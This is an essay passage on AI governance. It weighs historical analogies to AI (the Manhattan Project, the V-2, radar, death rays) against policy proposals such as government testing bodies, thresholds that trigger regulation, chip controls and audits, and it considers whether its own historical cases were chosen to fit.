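In *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critic on the forum LessWrong replies that AI's gradual effects do not show that it is like past technologies. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts much of the economic argument but not the safety argument, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that its makers did not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker need not wait for slow organisations to change. AI companies don't have to wait long either, since they use their own models in research as soon as they have them. Electricity is therefore a good comparison for AI's use in offices and factories, but a poor one for its use in hacking or AI research.

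Winter and Bullock want governments to gain the ability to regulate without yet deciding how. They would protect whistleblowers, fund testing bodies, pay experts more and require companies to report to the government. Their best argument is that a government that starts hiring when the danger is clear will finish too late. The obvious objection is that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They answer that elected politicians must supervise it, and they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposal. As a warning, they cite the US government's apparent use of powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute.

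Hendrycks and colleagues treat superintelligence as a matter of national security. They expect states to deter each other from seeking sole control of it by threatening to sabotage any attempt, and they want tight control of AI chips. They also oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, because China could see it by satellite and would respond. This is a strong reply to the argument that a state must build a technology before its rival does, because it considers how the rival would react. They are less careful with history. They recall that Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next day. But physicists discovered that uranium splits only five years later, so Rutherford's doubt fitted the evidence he had. Alexandr Wang, a co-author, also ran a company that sold services to AI developers and the government. Concern about AI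 extends beyond such firms, however. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Trump and Biden White Houses respectively, jointly called for mandatory safety audits and tighter chip controls.

Martin and Halina object to comparing AI to the Manhattan Project because the comparison gives AI credibility by association with a success. The bomb makers had a clear goal and knew at once when they had reached it, while researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. They also doubted that any AI project would attract as much money as the bomb, about $30 billion in today's prices, but private companies have since spent far more than that on AI. Martin and Halina's warning also applies to comparisons with death rays, which discredit AI by association with a failure.

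*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that a crash programme makes sense once a field reaches its "runway", the point at which researchers have divided the problem into parts that money can speed up. In 1932, no amount of money would have produced an atomic bomb by 1935. The Pentagon misjudged this in the 1980s, when it spent about $100 million a year for a decade on a premature attempt at something like AGI. Levin and Maas reply that if nine such attempts fail and the tenth succeeds, the possibility was still worth taking seriously. That is a better reason to watch for the runway than to start a crash programme. They put a modern Manhattan Project at about $80 billion a year, so ten attempts of three and a half years each would cost $2.8 trillion.

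### Four practices against the cases

Letting the government set the terms of a trial worked in 1924, when Matthews refused to try his ray on a government engine, and in 1810, when the brig Argus's defenses kept Fulton's boats away. But a government may not think of the right test. Navies tested submarines against warships, and none of the trials showed what they would do to merchant shipping. A government that tests AI only against its own list of dangers will probably make the same mistake. It should also pay some testers to look for uses that nobody has listed, and it should study what criminals actually do with AI, a subject on which Narayanan and Kapoor find strikingly little research.

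In 1909 the US Army got a working aeroplane by paying only for measured results, and it paid nothing to the bidders who failed. But the German rocket came close to the range and warhead that Dornberger had specified and was still a military failure, because he had specified the wrong things. Rules for AI can also specify the wrong things. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, which the governor vetoed, covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, Winter and Bullock write, the Chinese firm DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They would let an agency update such limits, and they favour rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs. Someone other than the developer would need to decide whether it has occurred.

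A state can use its own laboratory to judge claims, but the laboratory's experts may also have their own projects to defend. In-house experts led Britain to radar in 1935, but the Japanese army's laboratory spent the war working on a death ray, and Dornberger ended up promoting his own rocket. An agency that tests AI should therefore not build the government's models or promote its AI industry. Recruiting experts is also difficult because companies may pay many times a government salary. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve of private experts the government could call on in an emergency, though these experts might favor their employers.

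The raid on Peenemünde is a good example of preparing without waiting for agreement, because it made sense on most views of what was there. The German army's rocket factory of 1938 is a counterexample, because it made sense only if the rocket worked. But the raid also had terrible consequences for forced labourers, so a measure that makes sense under most forecasts can still do serious harm.

Several AI measures pass the same test as the raid. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), written with people who expect superintelligence soon, lists transparency, independent audits, government tracking of AI progress, and a ban on AI improving itself without monitoring. Open models fail the test because Narayanan and Kapoor think they make society more resilient if AI is an ordinary technology, but admit they could make a superintelligence harder to control. Chip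 controls also divide the camps, so a government cannot settle either question by looking for measures that everyone likes.

### Whether the cases were picked to fit

The cases from Fulton to the V-2 are not a random sample. They left good records, often because they were dramatic, and most come from Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Someone who started with radar and the uranium bomb would advise governments to fund bold physicists, but starting with Matthews and the V-2 would lead to the opposite advice. Vermeer's selection has a similar weakness, since he chose technologies that influential people were already proposing as models for AI.

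The cases therefore cannot show how often a practice succeeds, only what is possible. One Japanese laboratory is enough to show that in-house experts can waste years. The main argument for controlled tests does not depend on how the cases were selected, because the odds calculation for Matthews's ray applies to any claim. The cases also show that officials could arrange such tests cheaply and that some claimants refused them.

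The advice to prepare before experts agree depends much more on which cases are chosen, because its best evidence is a single raid whose effect is uncertain. A fairer check would start from a complete set of proposals, such as the 110 or so that the Naval Consulting Board sent to its committees. If the papers survive, a historian could record how the board judged each proposal, including the dull ones, and what became of it.
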